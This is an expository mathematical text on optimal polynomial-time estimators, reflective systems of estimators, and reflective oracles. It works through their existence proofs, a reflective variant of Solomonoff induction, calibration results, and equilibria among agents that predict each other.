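A distributional estimation problem consists of a probability distribution over questions for each size k, and a target function f that gives the true answer to each question. Questions are strings of bits, and answers are bounded numbers, where 1 means true and 0 means false. For example, a question of size k might be the product x of two random k-digit primes, with f(x) = 1 if the smaller prime ends in 3. Large primes end in 1, 3, 7 and 9 about equally often, so 0.25 is a sensible estimate for anyone who can't factor x.

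An estimator P is optimal if, for every rival Q that also runs in polynomial time,

average of (P(x) − f(x))² ≤ average of (Q(x) − f(x))² + ε(k).

The averages are over questions of size k and any random bits the programs use, and ε(k) is a term that tends to zero as k grows and may differ for each rival. Without this term, a rival could have a smaller error at some sizes by storing the answers to finitely many questions. An optimal estimator may have a large error, as long as no efficient rival has a noticeably smaller one.

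Cryptography provides an example in one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Suppose g is a one-to-one one-way function, and an estimator receives g(s) and a random string y of the same length as s. It must estimate whether the number of positions where s and y both have a 1 is odd. Goldreich and Levin proved that no efficient program can guess the answer noticeably better than chance. Kosoy deduces that always reporting 1/2 is optimal here. Its error is 0.25, even though g(s) and y together determine the answer.

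The licence plate bet fits the definition less well. A polynomial-time algorithm can test whether a number is prime, so an optimal estimator must be nearly certain about large numbers, and a report of 22% would be a mistake. A second parameter, the time allowance j, lets the report depend on how long the estimator has, as it did for the friend who tried only 2, 3 and 5. The estimator's running time must then be polynomial in k and j.

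### Errors that no efficient test can find

Suppose that a test S assigns each question a number between −1 and 1, possibly after looking at P's report, and runs in polynomial time. Let c be the average of (P(x) − f(x)) · S(x), which measures how far the test correlates with P's error. A rival can report P(x) − c · S(x) instead. Its mean squared error differs from P's by

−2c² + c² · (average of S²) ≤ −c².

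A correlation of 0.1 would therefore let the rival cut the error by at least 0.01. The rival needs a rough value of c, which a few bits of advice can supply. If P is optimal, c² is at most the vanishing term ε, so c is at most √ε.

Kosoy turns this into a second definition, which requires every efficient test to have a vanishing correlation with the error. This condition is called orthogonality by analogy with geometry, where the line from a point outside a plane to the nearest point on the plane is perpendicular to every direction within it. The efficient estimators correspond to the plane, although they do not strictly form one.

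The implication also runs the other way. For any rival Q, the difference Q − P is itself an efficient test, and

average of (Q − f)² = average of (P − f)² + average of (Q − P)² + 2 · average of (Q − P)(P − f).

The last term vanishes by orthogonality, so Q cannot do noticeably better than P. If Q also satisfies the condition, the average of (Q − P)² vanishes too. Two such estimators for the same target therefore give nearly the same estimates on nearly all questions.

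Calibration follows from a test that equals 1 when the report lies between a and b and 0 otherwise. If a share α of the questions receive such reports, the average truth among them lies between a − √(ε/α) and b + √(ε/α). With ε = 0.0001, the margin is 0.01 when all reports fall in the interval and 0.1 when only one in a hundred does. Unlike traders' orders in a logical inductor's market, this test is allowed to jump at a and b.

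Some laws of probability hold in the same approximate sense. If no question has both of two properties, adding their estimates gives an optimal estimate for a question having either one. To condition one property on another, we can divide the estimate for a question having both by the estimate for it having the second. The result is an optimal conditional estimate, as long as the second property isn't too rare.

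### Existence with and without advice

Advice is a short string that depends on k and j but not on the question. If any computation can produce it, it can be seen as the result of a long computation done in advance. The length of logarithmic advice is proportional to the logarithm of the parameters, or about 20 bits when a million steps are allowed.

With logarithmic advice, every distributional estimation problem has an optimal estimator, even if no program can compute the target. Kosoy calls the construction "rather trivial". The advice specifies which program of the permitted length has the smallest mean squared error when run for j steps, and the estimator runs that program and returns its output. Any other polynomial-time estimator, with its own advice written in, becomes one of the permitted programs once the allowance is larger by some polynomial, so with that larger allowance the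 optimal estimator does at least as well.

The difficulty is getting back from the larger time allowance to the original one. Suppose the allowance grows by repeated squaring, from 10 steps to 100, then 10,000 and so on. On yes-or-no questions, always reporting 0.5 already gives an error of 0.25, and the error can't go below 0. Later improvements therefore add up to at most 0.25, which over 25 squarings is an average of at most 0.01 each. Extra time can make a large difference at only a few stages.

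Kosoy defines "vanishing" to match. The term ε(k, j) vanishes if the sum over j ≥ 2 of ε(k, j)/(j log j) is at most M · log log p(k), for some constant M and polynomial p. The total weight is about the same for each range of allowances from j to j². The standard is lenient, since an error of 0.1 at every allowance up to 2^((log₂ k)²), and of 0 afterwards, would still count as vanishing. For k = 1,024 that limit is 2^100, or about 10^30 steps.

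Without advice, optimal estimators can fail to exist. Suppose that all questions of size k have the same answer, which is whether the kth program halts. One constant estimator always reports 0, another always reports 1, and at each size one of them is right. An optimal estimator has to do nearly as well as both at every size, so its error must approach zero as k grows. It would then solve the halting problem for all large k, which is impossible. One bit of advice per size, giving whether the kth program halts, would be enough.

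An important class of problems needs no advice. In the example with the primes, a program can choose the two primes first, note whether the smaller one ends in 3, and then multiply them. This produces typical questions with known answers without factoring anything. Kosoy calls a problem samplable if an efficient program can produce questions with approximately the right distribution, together with answers that are correct on average. The estimator generates such samples, tries every short program on them, and answers the new question with the program that had the smallest error on the samples. It needs only as much advice as the sampler does.

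Kosoy's version is a brute-force search. At an allowance of 1,022 steps, it tries all 2,047 programs of up to ten bits on 10,000 samples each. This takes up to about 20 billion steps to choose among programs too short to do much. The running time is still polynomial, so the theorem holds.

### When the target depends on the estimators

Kosoy left out of the paper some results on systems of optimal estimators for functions that depend on the estimators themselves. These results concern reflective systems, which are collections of estimation problems, each with its own distribution over questions and a target fₙ(x, π). Here n labels the problem, x is the question, and π lists the programs that all the estimators run, at every size and allowance, with their advice written in. Ann's and Bob's questions about each other form a reflective system with two problems, and Example B forms one with a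 single problem.

Each target must be continuous in π, meaning that finitely many of the programs determine the target to any desired accuracy. This differs from the continuity that Brouwer's theorem requires. A program is a finite string, so a target can jump when a particular program's output crosses 0.8. The condition still rules out the earlier question of whether infinitely many reports are above 0.5.

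The ordinary existence theorem doesn't apply because it relies on choosing the best program for a fixed target. In example B, choosing an estimator changes the target it is scored against. If the target is 1, the best program reports 1, which makes the target 0. The best program for that target reports 0, which makes the target 1 again.

Random advice breaks this cycle. For each problem, size and allowance, the advice is now a probability distribution over short strings instead of one string. The system's target for a question is then the average of fₙ(x, π) over independent draws of all the advice. In example B, this average is the probability that a draw leads to a report below 0.8. A collection of estimators is an optimal system if each estimator is optimal for the averaged target that the whole collection produces.

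### The best-response proof

Every reflective system has an optimal system of estimators with random logarithmic advice. The proof begins with the set of candidate systems, each of which assigns probabilities, for each problem, size and allowance j, to the first j programs in a fixed list ordered from shortest to longest. These programs have at most about log₂ j bits, so naming one takes logarithmic advice. The set of candidates is convex. It is also compact, like the set of infinite lists of probabilities in the earlier proofs.

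Now fix a candidate θ. It determines a distribution over π, and so each program has an average squared error against fₙ(x, π), where x is a random question and π is a random draw from θ. Another candidate θ′ is a best response to θ if, in every position, it gives positive probability only to programs with the smallest error. The map from θ to its set of best responses satisfies Kakutani's conditions:

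- Every θ has a best response, because each position offers only finitely many programs, and at least one of them has the smallest error.
- A mixture of two best responses is a best response, because it still uses only programs with the smallest error.
- The graph is closed, because the continuity of fₙ makes each program's error vary continuously with θ. A program that is best along a sequence of candidates is therefore still best at the limit.

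There are infinitely many positions, so the proof uses the Kakutani–Glicksberg–Fan theorem. It gives a candidate σ that is a best response to itself.

This is not yet optimality, because σ minimises the error against randomly drawn targets, while the definition uses their average. Let r be a program's report and m the averaged target for the same question. Since the program and π come from independent draws,

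average of (r − fₙ(x, π))² = (r − m)² + variance of fₙ(x, π).

The variance does not depend on which program produces r, so a program that minimizes error against the drawn targets also minimizes error against the averaged target.

The rest of the argument follows the ordinary theorem. A polynomial-time rival, with its advice written in, appears on the list once the allowance is larger by some polynomial. From then on σ does at least as well as the rival, and the definition of "vanishing" is lenient enough to cover the difference between the two allowances. Throughout, the rival estimates the target that σ produces. The proof doesn't address what would happen to the target if the rival replaced σ.

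### Example B in hundredths

Suppose that the available programs each output a fixed multiple of 0.01. Let the advice select the program that reports 0.79 with probability 0.795 and the program that reports 0.80 with probability 0.205. A draw leads to a report below 0.8 with probability 0.795, so the averaged target is 0.795. This lies exactly halfway between the two reports, so both programs are best responses:

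| Report | Squared distance from 0.795 | Variance of the drawn target | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.78 | 0.000225 | 0.162975 | 0.163200 |
| 0.79 | 0.000025 | 0.162975 | 0.163000 |
| 0.80 | 0.000025 | 0.162975 | 0.163000 |
| 0.81 | 0.000225 | 0.162975 | 0.163200 |

No other split of probability between 0.79 and 0.80 works. If the program that reports 0.79 had probability 0.797, the target would be 0.797, and the only best response would be 0.80. With reports in thousandths, the solution is 0.799 with probability 0.7995 and 0.800 otherwise. As the reports become finer, the target approaches 0.8, which matches the reflective distribution and the logical inductor.

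Orthogonality holds only up to the rounding error. For example, the test that equals 1 when the report is 0.79 and 0 otherwise has a correlation with the error of 0.795 × (0.79 − 0.795), or about −0.004. With reports in thousandths, the correlation is about −0.0004. A sharp test therefore cannot push the correlation beyond the rounding error here, even though a trader with sharp orders could defeat any market on the same sentence.

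This is because the definition compares each report with the averaged target, not with the truth value that the report itself produces. If one draw determined both the report and the truth of the sentence, as it did for the forecaster that randomised between 0.79 and 0.81, the same test would give a correlation of about −0.17. The estimator is therefore optimal for the probability that a fresh draw makes the sentence true, which differs from the truth of the sentence about its actual report.

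Another difficulty is that the sentence has to name the estimator it is about, including its time allowance. The vanishing term is a weighted average over allowances, so an arbitrary mistake at one allowance for each size doesn't affect optimality. The definition alone therefore permits any report at the named allowance. The solution in the table relies on the stronger property that σ is a best response in every position.

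The definition constrains the answer only if the question involves many allowances. One such question is how likely the report is to be below 0.8 when the allowance is random. The value 0.795 can then also arise without random advice, if the estimators with 79.5% of the weight report 0.79 and the others report 0.80.

### Replacing random advice with one program

Random advice can be necessary even though a program can toss its own coins, because the target can depend on the program's text, and therefore on how the program uses its coins. Suppose the target is 1 if the program's average report is below 0.8, and 0 otherwise. Any single program makes this target exactly 0 or exactly 1, however many coins it tosses. A random choice among programs still works, because the target averaged over those programs can take values between 0 and 1.

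A second theorem allows deterministic advice under stricter conditions. The system must contain only finitely many problems, and the targets may depend on the estimators' reports, averaged over their coins, but not on the text of their programs. Similar reports must also lead to similar targets. Let q and q′ be two possible sets of reports, and let D be their mean squared difference over questions, problems and allowances. The condition, a version of what mathematicians call Hölder continuity, is

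average over x of (fₙ(x, q) − fₙ(x, q′))² ≤ c · D^α,

where α lies between 0 and 1 (and may equal 1), and c is the same for all sizes.

The proof starts from the system with random advice and holds its averaged targets fixed. For each problem, size and allowance, it replaces the distribution over advice with the single string that gives the smallest error. The smallest error is never above the average, so the new estimators are also optimal for the old targets. Two optimal estimators for the same target give similar reports, so the new reports are close to the old ones. By the Hölder condition, the new targets are then close to the old targets. The new estimators are therefore optimal for the targets they produce, although the vanishing term may shrink more slowly.

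If the quantity is 0.1 + 0.8q, where q is the report averaged over allowances, the condition holds with α = 1 and c = 0.64. The deterministic reports then approach 0.5, as in example A. The version of example A with digits of π fails the condition because the condition must hold for every possible set of reports, including reports that track the digits, and a tiny change to those reports could reverse most of the answers.

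Example B fails the condition more directly. The reports 0.79 and 0.80 have a squared difference of 0.0001, but changing the report from 0.79 to 0.80 changes the answer from 1 to 0. Replacing the random advice with "report 0.79" would move the target from 0.795 to 1. The smoothed version, in which the frequency falls from 1 to 0 between 0.79 and 0.81, satisfies the condition with c = 2,500. Precision matters when the constant is this large, as it did for the predictor that rounds to whole percentages.

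### Agents that predict each other

Reflective systems can describe players who each have a model of the others. Kosoy compares this to reflective oracles, which do the same for players without time limits. In each game, a random situation x of size k determines the payoffs, which lie between 0 and 1. The numbers of players and actions are fixed and finite. The players follow causal decision theory, which evaluates an action by its effects and holds fixed everything the action doesn't cause.

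A player needs to know what payoff would follow from each of its possible actions. The target is therefore the expected payoff if the player takes action a in situation x while the other players act on their own estimates. The other players' targets depend in turn on the first player, so the estimation problems together form a reflective system. By the first existence theorem, this system has an optimal system of estimators. Each player then chooses the action with the highest estimated payoff and breaks ties at random.

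When estimates contain random errors, the highest one is usually too high. If ten actions are all worth 0.5, for example, the highest estimate will probably be above 0.5. Orthogonality rules out a persistent bias like this because "the player chooses action a" is itself an efficient test. The estimates for the chosen actions are therefore correct on average, as are the estimates for the actions that any other efficient strategy would choose. Since the player's own strategy has the highest estimated payoff in every situation, no efficient alternative can have a noticeably higher actual payoff on average.

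The distribution over questions gives every action equal probability, so an optimal estimator has to be accurate about actions the player never takes. This avoids the problem in Vovk's example of the person who always chose 0, because the targets include the alternatives by definition.

In matching pennies, where one player wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ, the outcome is an even mixture of heads and tails. If one player showed heads 60% of the time, the other's estimates would favour one side, and the first player would then do better with tails. The general theorem gives an approximate Nash equilibrium among strategies within certain resource limits.

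The theorem's limits are loose. Each player's time allowance is random, with a maximum of 2 to the power (log₂ k)^φ, where φ is a function of k that grows without bound. The alternative strategies have a smaller limit, with φ^(1−δ) in place of φ for some δ between 0 and 1. Switching can gain a player at most a constant times some positive power of 1/φ. For k = 1,024 and φ = 2, the maximum allowance is 2^100 steps, and alternatives with δ = 0.5 may use about 2^26. Halving the bound on the gain requires at least doubling φ, which for the same k raises the maximum from 2^100 to at least 2^10,000 steps.

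Causal decision theory also affects which outcomes are possible. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, so the estimates favour defection, even though both players would do better if both cooperated. This is true even when both players run the same program, because the target changes one player's action while holding the other player's estimates fixed.

A variation replaces strict maximisers with players who choose each action with probability proportional to 2^(u/T), where u is the action's estimated payoff and T > 0 is the temperature. If two actions have estimated payoffs of 0.6 and 0.5, a player with T = 0.1 chooses the first two-thirds of the time. If the estimates are 0.501 and 0.500, the same player chooses the first about 50.2% of the time, while a maximiser always chooses it. These players reach a similar equilibrium, in which each approximately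 maximises its average payoff plus T times the entropy of its choice, a measure of how random the choice is.

Because the choices change gradually, similar estimates lead to similar behaviour, and deterministic advice is enough. The theorem requires all players to have the same φ. The temperature may stay constant or fall towards zero more slowly than φ^(−1/4).

### Advice without an algorithm

An estimator with the right advice answers within its time limit, but the theorems don't provide a way to obtain that advice, which may take a lot of computation or be impossible to compute. Kosoy therefore calls such estimators "semi-realistic". In an ordinary problem, the advice encodes the result of comparing all short programs on the true answers. In a reflective system, it also encodes a fixed point that links every estimator to every other.

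Even when all the targets are computable, finding this fixed point can require a very large search. With one problem, one size and an allowance of 1,000 steps, the advice is a distribution over 1,000 programs and so has 999 free probabilities. The existence theorem doesn't contradict the evidence that fixed points are hard to find, because whoever supplies the advice has to do the search.

The method for samplable problems doesn't obviously remove the need for this search. It learns from questions with known answers, but in a reflective system the answers depend on the outputs of the estimator being trained. A sampler that ran the finished estimator to get these answers would restart the regress of self-simulation. One could instead train a sequence of estimators, each on the previous one's answers, but in example B such a sequence can cycle forever, as repeated correction does.

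All the estimators must also get their advice from the same fixed point. In example C with reports in hundredths, the advice may always lead to 0, always lead to 1, or lead to 0.51 with probability 0.505 and to 0.50 otherwise. The uniqueness theorem doesn't determine which solution occurs, because it applies to a fixed target and each solution has a different one. When Ann and Bob are each asked whether the other's report is above 0.5, Ann's advice may come from the solution in which both report 0, and Bob's from the one in which both report 1. Ann then reports 0 and Bob reports 1, so both are completely wrong even though each received advice from an optimal system.

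## Reflective oracles: machines that can ask about machines like themselves

Ann and Bob went wrong because their advice came from two different fixed points. A reflective oracle prevents this by giving every machine access to the same fixed point, and it removes the time limit. In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers a certain kind of question in one step. The best-known example, a halting oracle, determines whether an ordinary program ever stops. It can't answer questions about programs that use a halting oracle, so it doesn't help with self-reference. A reflective oracle can answer questions about programs that use it, as long as it is allowed to answer at random sometimes.

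### The query and the rule for answers

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) starts from machines that can toss coins and call an oracle O. Each machine is meant to output a single bit. In the form that later papers use, a query consists of a machine M, a history x and a rational threshold p between 0 and 1. The history is the possibly empty string of bits that M receives as input, such as a weather record. The query means roughly "given x, does M output 1 with probability above p?"

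Suppose first that M always halts, and let q be the probability that M outputs 1 when it receives x and uses O. The oracle is reflective if it obeys this rule for every query:

- if p is below q, O answers 1;
- if p is above q, O answers 0;
- if p equals q, O may give either answer, with any probabilities.

Repeated calls are independent, even when the query is the same.

The rule needs an addition for machines that may run forever. Suppose M outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise never stops. O must then apply the rule as if M output 1 with some fixed probability q between 0.3 and 0.5. In general, q must be at least the probability of a 1 and at most one minus the probability of a 0. This divides the missing probability between the two outputs, so every machine gets a complete probability distribution, called its completion. For a machine that never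 halts, q can be any number from 0 to 1. A reflective oracle, unlike a halting oracle, therefore need not distinguish a machine that outputs 1 from one that runs forever. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, extend the definition to machines with any finite set of outputs. Each output then has its own q, and these must add up to 1.

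A machine can use bisection to narrow q down to an interval of width 1/1,024 in ten queries. *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) describes how it can also output 1 with probability exactly q. The machine tosses a fair coin and queries O at the threshold 0.5. On heads, it outputs O's answer. On tails, it moves the threshold to 0.75 if the answer was 1 or to 0.25 if it was 0, then repeats, halving the step each time. The successive answers are the binary digits of q. The machine outputs the first digit with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4, and so on, so its total probability of outputting 1 is q. If q is 0.7, for example, the sum begins 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/16. The procedure takes two queries on average, however long M itself would run.

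### The machine that does the opposite

Let L be a machine that queries O about itself at the threshold 0.5 and outputs the opposite of the answer. If L output 1 with probability above 0.5, O would always answer 1, so L would always output 0, a contradiction. If the probability were below 0.5, O would always answer 0, so L would always output 1, also a contradiction. L must therefore output 1 with probability exactly 0.5, which means that O answers 1 half the time. The rule allows this because the threshold equals q. Wyeth and colleagues point out that every reflective oracle must answer this query the same way.

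The three running examples also have versions for machines. The version of example B is L with its threshold changed to 0.8. It outputs 1 with probability 0.8, and O answers 1 with probability 0.2. In the version of example C, the machine outputs O's answer about itself at the threshold 0.5 without reversing it. This machine may output 1 with probability 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on the oracle. In the version of example A, the machine outputs 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 with probability 0.1, and otherwise imitates itself with the coin-tossing procedure. If q is its probability of outputting 1, then q = 0.1 + 0.8q, so q is 0.5.

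A machine can't avoid the rule by measuring its own q more precisely. Suppose it finds q to twenty binary places and outputs 1 only if the result is below 0.8. Its output then changes from 1 to 0 at some threshold t within a millionth of 0.8, and t is one of the thresholds that the bisection can use. The same argument as for L shows that q must equal t, so the tie moves to t, and O answers at random when the bisection reaches it.

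### Why a reflective oracle exists

The proof in *Reflective Oracles* involves finding two lists of numbers at once. The first gives, for every query, the probability that O answers 1. The second gives every machine a value, meant to be the probability that the machine outputs 1. A machine partway through its computation counts as another machine, so the second list also covers every intermediate state.

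Given any pair of lists, the proof defines a set of permitted new pairs. The new answer to a query must be 1 if the machine's old value is above the threshold and 0 if it is below, and it can be anything if they are equal. The new value of a machine depends on its next step:

- If the machine halts with output 0 or 1, its value is that output.
- If it takes an ordinary step, its value is the old value of the state it reaches.
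- If it tosses a coin, its value is the average of the old values of the two possible next states, weighted by the coin's probabilities.
- If it calls the oracle, its value is the same kind of average, weighted by the old probabilities of the two answers.

Kakutani's conditions hold for much the same reasons as in the proof for reflective distributions. In particular, the graph is closed because the rule constrains an answer only when the value and the threshold differ. The infinite-dimensional version of the theorem then gives a pair that belongs to the set the map assigns to it.

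We still have to show that the values in this pair are correct. By counting steps, we can show that a machine's value is at least the probability that it outputs 1 within any given number of steps, and at most one minus the probability that it outputs 0 within that number. If the machine always halts, both bounds converge to the true probability as the number of steps grows. If it runs forever, each state only has to have the same value as the next, so any value is consistent, and this freedom is where the completion comes from.

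When only finitely many queries matter, *Reflective Oracles* also gives a more elementary proof. If there are n queries, and the machines in them query only each other, at most B times per run, the paper constructs a game with n(2B + 1) players whose Nash equilibria give valid answers. For L, the game has three players. The main player chooses 1 or 0, and the probability of choosing 1 is the probability that O answers 1. A second player copies this probability, and a third plays a variant of matching pennies that forces the copy to be exact. The main player's payoff for choosing 1 is the probability that L outputs 1, which is one minus the copied probability, and the payoff for choosing 0 is 0.5. The main player mixes only when the two payoffs are equal, so the probability that O answers 1 is again 0.5.

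### Approximating an oracle in the limit

The general existence proof doesn't give a method for finding an oracle. Wyeth and colleagues credit the first limit-computable reflective oracle to Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016). They extend the construction to machines with more than two outputs.

The construction uses a program that lists all queries in a fixed order and searches through finite tables. A table at level k gives, for each of the first k queries, a probability of answering 1 that is a multiple of 2^(−k). To test a table, the program runs the machines in these queries for at most k steps. When a machine calls the oracle, the program returns each answer with the table's probability minus 2^(−k), and ends the run with the remaining probability. It also ends the run if the machine makes a query that isn't in the table. This makes the output probabilities underestimates, so the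 program rejects a table only if it is certainly wrong.

Suppose the query about L is among the first three, and L needs at most three steps. If the table gives this query a probability of 0, O answers 0 with probability at least 7/8 in the test, so L outputs 1 with probability at least 7/8. This is above 0.5, so the rule requires the answer 1, and the program rejects the table. At this level, only 3/8, 1/2 and 5/8 are possible for this query.

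A table at level k + 1 extends one at level k if no earlier entry changes by more than 2^(−k−1). The program keeps extending its current table and goes back to an earlier one when no extension passes this test. Rounding the entries of a reflective oracle gives an infinite chain of tables that all pass, so the search never runs out of tables. Each level has only finitely many tables, so the program goes back to it only finitely often. Every entry therefore converges, and the limit is a reflective oracle.

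As with limit-computable distributions, the guesses converge, but the program can't compute how close they are to their limits. On the chain the program finally settles on, an entry at level k is within 2^(−k) of its limit. But the program can't confirm that it has reached this chain, because a contradiction may appear only after many more steps. The search is also very large. For machines that output bits, where one probability per query is enough, there are 1,025^10 (about 10^30) tables at level 10.

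Other reflective oracles are far from computable. An oracle may assign any output probabilities to a machine that never halts, and these probabilities can encode arbitrary information. Wyeth and colleagues observe that every probability distribution over sequences is computable with some reflective oracle, although no single oracle works for all distributions.

### A predictor that belongs to its own class

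Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in 1964, predicts the next bit of a sequence by treating every program as a hypothesis. A hypothesis whose shortest description has K bits gets weight 2^(−K), and the predictor uses the weighted mixture to make its forecasts. The mixture therefore gives every string at least 2^(−K) times the probability the hypothesis gives it.

This guarantee can be stated in terms of logarithmic loss, which is log₂(1/r), where r is the probability the forecast gave to the bit that occurred. A forecast of 0.5 always loses one bit, and a certain and correct forecast loses nothing. The mixture's total loss never exceeds that of a hypothesis with a 100-bit description by more than 100 bits, however long the sequence. If the hypothesis is true, the mixture's forecasts approach those of the hypothesis.

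Some programs stop producing output and run forever, and no program can list exactly the ones that don't. Ordinary Solomonoff induction therefore includes all programs, and some of its probability goes to sequences that break off. A program can approximate the mixture's probability for a string from below, but a forecast is the ratio of two such probabilities and is in general only limit-computable. A world that uses these forecasts to choose its next bit is therefore not generally among the hypotheses. Kusum (2026) notes in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* that adding a deterministic oracle doesn't help, because the forecasts are then only limit-computable relative to that oracle. A stronger oracle can compute them, but it also adds new hypotheses, and it can't compute the best predictor for the larger class.

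A reflective oracle breaks this pattern because it completes every machine. The hypotheses are now the completions of all machines that use O, so a program can list them, and any machine with access to O can compute their forecasts. *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* describes a machine that predicts by sampling. It draws a hypothesis at random according to the weights and accepts it with the probability that the hypothesis gives to the history so far. If it rejects the hypothesis, it draws another. Once it accepts one, it outputs a bit drawn from that hypothesis's forecast.

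Suppose there are only two equally weighted hypotheses, a fair coin and a source that always outputs 1, and the history is 111. The sampling machine accepts the coin with probability 1/8 and the constant source with probability 1, so it uses the coin one time in nine. It then outputs 1 with probability 8/9 + 1/9 × 1/2, or about 0.94, as Bayes' rule gives. Sampling doesn't work with the weights 2^(−K), which a program can approximate only from one side. Wyeth and colleagues instead use a machine that looks up its own completed probabilities through the oracle.

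Either way, the predictor is itself a machine that uses O, so it belongs to the class of machines it predicts well. It can therefore handle a world that always outputs the bit to which the predictor assigns the lower probability. Such a world has to query O to find out which bit that is. If the forecast is exactly 0.5, O may answer at random, and the world then produces random bits, for which 0.5 is correct. *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* states that the predictor converges to perfect predictions in every world that a machine with access to O can run, including this one. In Oakes's and Dawid's argument, by contrast, the weather depends on an exact comparison of the forecast with 0.5, and the forecaster is wrong every day.

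### Learning that every even bit is a copy

Belonging to its own class also helps the predictor with sequences that no hypothesis in the class fully describes. For example, if every even bit copies the bit before it but the odd bits follow no computable rule, half of the sequence is easy to predict. But the guarantee for Solomonoff induction doesn't apply, because it assumes that some hypothesis describes the whole sequence.

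Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane showed in 2011 that ordinary Solomonoff induction can fail here. As Kusum recounts, they use the predictor's own forecasts to choose the odd bits so that, at infinitely many even positions, the predicted probability of the correct bit stays below some fixed number less than 1. The predictor never fully learns the copying rule, even though the rule holds throughout. A normalised version, which rescales the forecasts so that the probabilities of the two possible bits add up to 1, does learn it.

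Kusum shows that the reflective predictor also learns the rule by comparing the predictor with a specially built hypothesis. This hypothesis repeats the predictor's forecasts at odd positions and assigns probability 1 to the next bit being a copy at even positions. A machine with access to O can compute the predictor's forecasts, so the hypothesis belongs to the reflective class. The same argument doesn't work for ordinary Solomonoff induction, because its forecasts are not computable and the hypothesis may fall outside its class.

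Suppose the hypothesis has a description of c bits. Its total loss can never be more than c bits below the predictor's. The two lose the same amount at odd positions because they make the same forecasts there, and the hypothesis loses nothing at even positions. The predictor's total loss over all even positions is therefore at most c bits. Each time it gives the correct even bit a probability below 0.9, it loses more than 0.152 bits, so with c = 100 this can happen at most 657 times. There is a similar finite limit for every other threshold below 1, so the probability it gives the correct even bit approaches 1.

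### Rules that leave some bits open

This argument extends to every hypothesis that one can build from the predictor's forecasts. Write ξ for the predictor and let ρ be any member of the reflective class. Let ν be a hypothesis that a program can compute from ρ's forecasts, and let K be the length in bits of the shortest such program. Kusum's comparison bound says that there is a constant C, which depends on ρ but not on ν, such that for every sequence and every number of bits n,

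(ξ's total loss over the first n bits) − (ν's total loss) ≤ K + C.

The sequence doesn't have to come from any hypothesis in the class. If ρ is ξ itself, the bound covers every rule for revising some of ξ's forecasts and keeping the rest, so a short rule can improve on ξ by only a small total amount.

Kusum applies this to interval models, which give only a range for the next bit's probability. An interval model consists of two computable functions, l and u, which give a lower and an upper limit for the probability of a 1 after each history. For example, a model might set a lower limit of 0.7 after two 1s and allow any probability from 0 to 1 otherwise. Many probability laws are compatible with such a model, including ones that no machine with access to O can compute.

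Let dₜ be the distance from ξ's forecast at time t to the permitted interval, which is 0 if the forecast is inside it. If K is the length of the shortest program for l and u, the theorem says that, under every compatible law,

2 × expected value of (d₁² + d₂² + ...) ≤ (K + C) ln 2.

The constant C doesn't depend on the model. If K + C is 100, the expected sum is at most about 35, so the expected number of forecasts that miss the interval by more than 0.1 is at most about 3,466. The distance also tends to 0 with probability 1. In this proof, the comparison hypothesis replaces any forecast that falls outside the interval with the nearest endpoint. Another theorem covers events that depend on the next m bits together, and its bound grows somewhat faster than m.

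The copying rule is a special case in which the interval is a single point at even positions and runs from 0 to 1 at odd ones. Rules that give a probability for the selected bits are another special case. If a computable rule says that every third bit is a 1 with probability 0.7, the forecasts for those bits approach 0.7, regardless of how the other bits are produced. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane asked whether normalised Solomonoff induction learns random patterns of this kind. Kusum answers the question for the reflective version but not for the ordinary one.

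### Calibration on every sequence

The comparison bound also implies a form of calibration on every sequence. Let pₜ be the forecast that bit t will be a 1, and let w be a computable function that gives each forecast a weight between 0 and 1. Kusum proves that if the weights add up to infinity, the weighted average of outcome minus forecast tends to 0. If these weights are positive only for forecasts between 0.6 and 0.7, for example, the weighted frequency of 1s after such forecasts ends up in that range or arbitrarily close to it. The general theorem for logical inductors guarantees only that the average repeatedly comes close to 0. The result here is stronger because the predictor receives each outcome before making the next forecast.

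The proof turns a bias into a profitable revision. Suppose the forecasts are too low on average. A rival hypothesis could then raise them slightly. For a small rational number y, it multiplies the probability of a 1 by 1 + y · w(p) · (1 − p), and the probability of a 0 by 1 − y · w(p) · p, so that the two still add up to 1. The comparison bound limits the rival's total gain to some constant A, here measured with natural logarithms. If W is the total weight so far, this implies

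weighted average error ≤ A/(yW) + y.

If y = 0.01, the total weight W is one million and the limit is 100 bits (so A is about 69), the average error is at most about 0.017. As W grows, the first term goes to zero, and y can be as small as we like, so the bias must also go to zero. The same argument with −y covers forecasts that are too high.

On the contrary sequence, where the next bit is 1 exactly when the forecast is below 0.5, the predictor therefore behaves like the defensive forecaster. Its forecasts approach 0.5, because if they stayed further away, a weight on those forecasts would reveal a lasting error. A computable weight can't jump at 0.5, so it can't be used to detect the errors there.

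The predictor's forecasts contain enough information to build many hypotheses in the reflective class. Kusum also constructs an equally good predictor whose forecasts are enough to build all of them. The construction sets aside the histories 0, 10, 110, 1110 and so on, and uses each to store one forecast of one hypothesis. If that forecast is p, the new predictor's forecast there is 1/3 + p/3, which determines p. No sequence passes through more than one of these histories, so at most one forecast changes along any sequence. It is unknown whether the original predictor's forecasts are already enough to build every hypothesis in the class.

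### Players who learn to predict each other

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced reflective oracles to study players who are ordinary parts of each other's world. Suppose a player has two actions, 0 and 1, with expected payoffs u₀ and u₁ between 0 and 1. Let E be a machine that outputs 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2. This probability is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better, so the player can query the oracle O about E at the threshold 1/2 and use the answer as its action. If u₀ = 1 and u₁ = 0.75, E outputs 1 with probability 0.375, so O returns 0 and the player takes action 0. If the expected payoffs are equal, O may answer at random, but both actions are then equally good.

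The payoffs may depend on other players who choose in the same way. Matching pennies then has the same structure as the first puzzle about Ann and Bob, and in the only consistent solution both players show heads exactly half the time. *Reflective Oracles* proves that the players' choices form a Nash equilibrium if and only if O obeys its rule on their queries. If a game has several equilibria, the oracle determines which one they play.

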